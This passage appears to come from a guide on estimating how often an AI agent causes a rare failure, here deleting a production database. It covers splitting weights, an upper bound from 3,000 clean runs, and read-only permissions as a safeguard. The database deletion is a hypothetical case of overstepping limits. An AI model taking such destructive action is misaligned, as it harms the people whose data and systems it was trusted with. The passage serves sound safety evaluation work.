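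The evaluator should also calculate what share of the estimate comes from the run with the largest weight. In the ideal case, all the failures have the same weight, so each contributes about 0.2%. Suppose one run deletes the database without reaching the first level, and the evaluator has not copied it. Its weight is 1/3,000, so the estimate rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, and that one run accounts for 99.6% of it. The evaluator should keep the run, treat the new estimate as very uncertain and investigate how the run led to the deletion.

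It is safest to add up the weights by starting run before making this comparison. If the evaluator had copied the run seven times just before the deletion and all seven copies had failed, each would contribute only about 14%, even though all seven depended on the same start. Even if the largest share is small, that is only weak reassurance, because a route that never appears in the sample contributes no weight.

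### What 3,000 clean runs leave open

Suppose that every check comes out well, the splitting estimate is 10⁻⁶ and none of the 3,000 unselected runs contains a failure. If the true failure probability were q, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

q ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

This is the 95% upper bound from the unselected runs. It covers failures by any route and is a thousand times the splitting estimate. The table shows how easily the unselected runs could miss a route that neither score detects.

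| Probability of the unscored route | Compared with the splitting estimate | Chance that 3,000 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 times | 5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 times | 74% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 times | 97% |

The evaluator should therefore report both an estimate of about 10⁻⁶ per session for the routes that the scores cover and an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, for all routes combined. Over a million sessions, the estimate corresponds to about one deleted database, while the bound allows for up to a thousand.

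Lowering the general bound to 10⁻⁶ by testing alone would take about three million unselected runs without a failure, far more than the splitting test uses. Restricting the agent's permissions to a read-only copy of production can do more, because it blocks every route in which the agent writes directly to the live database, including routes nobody thought to score.
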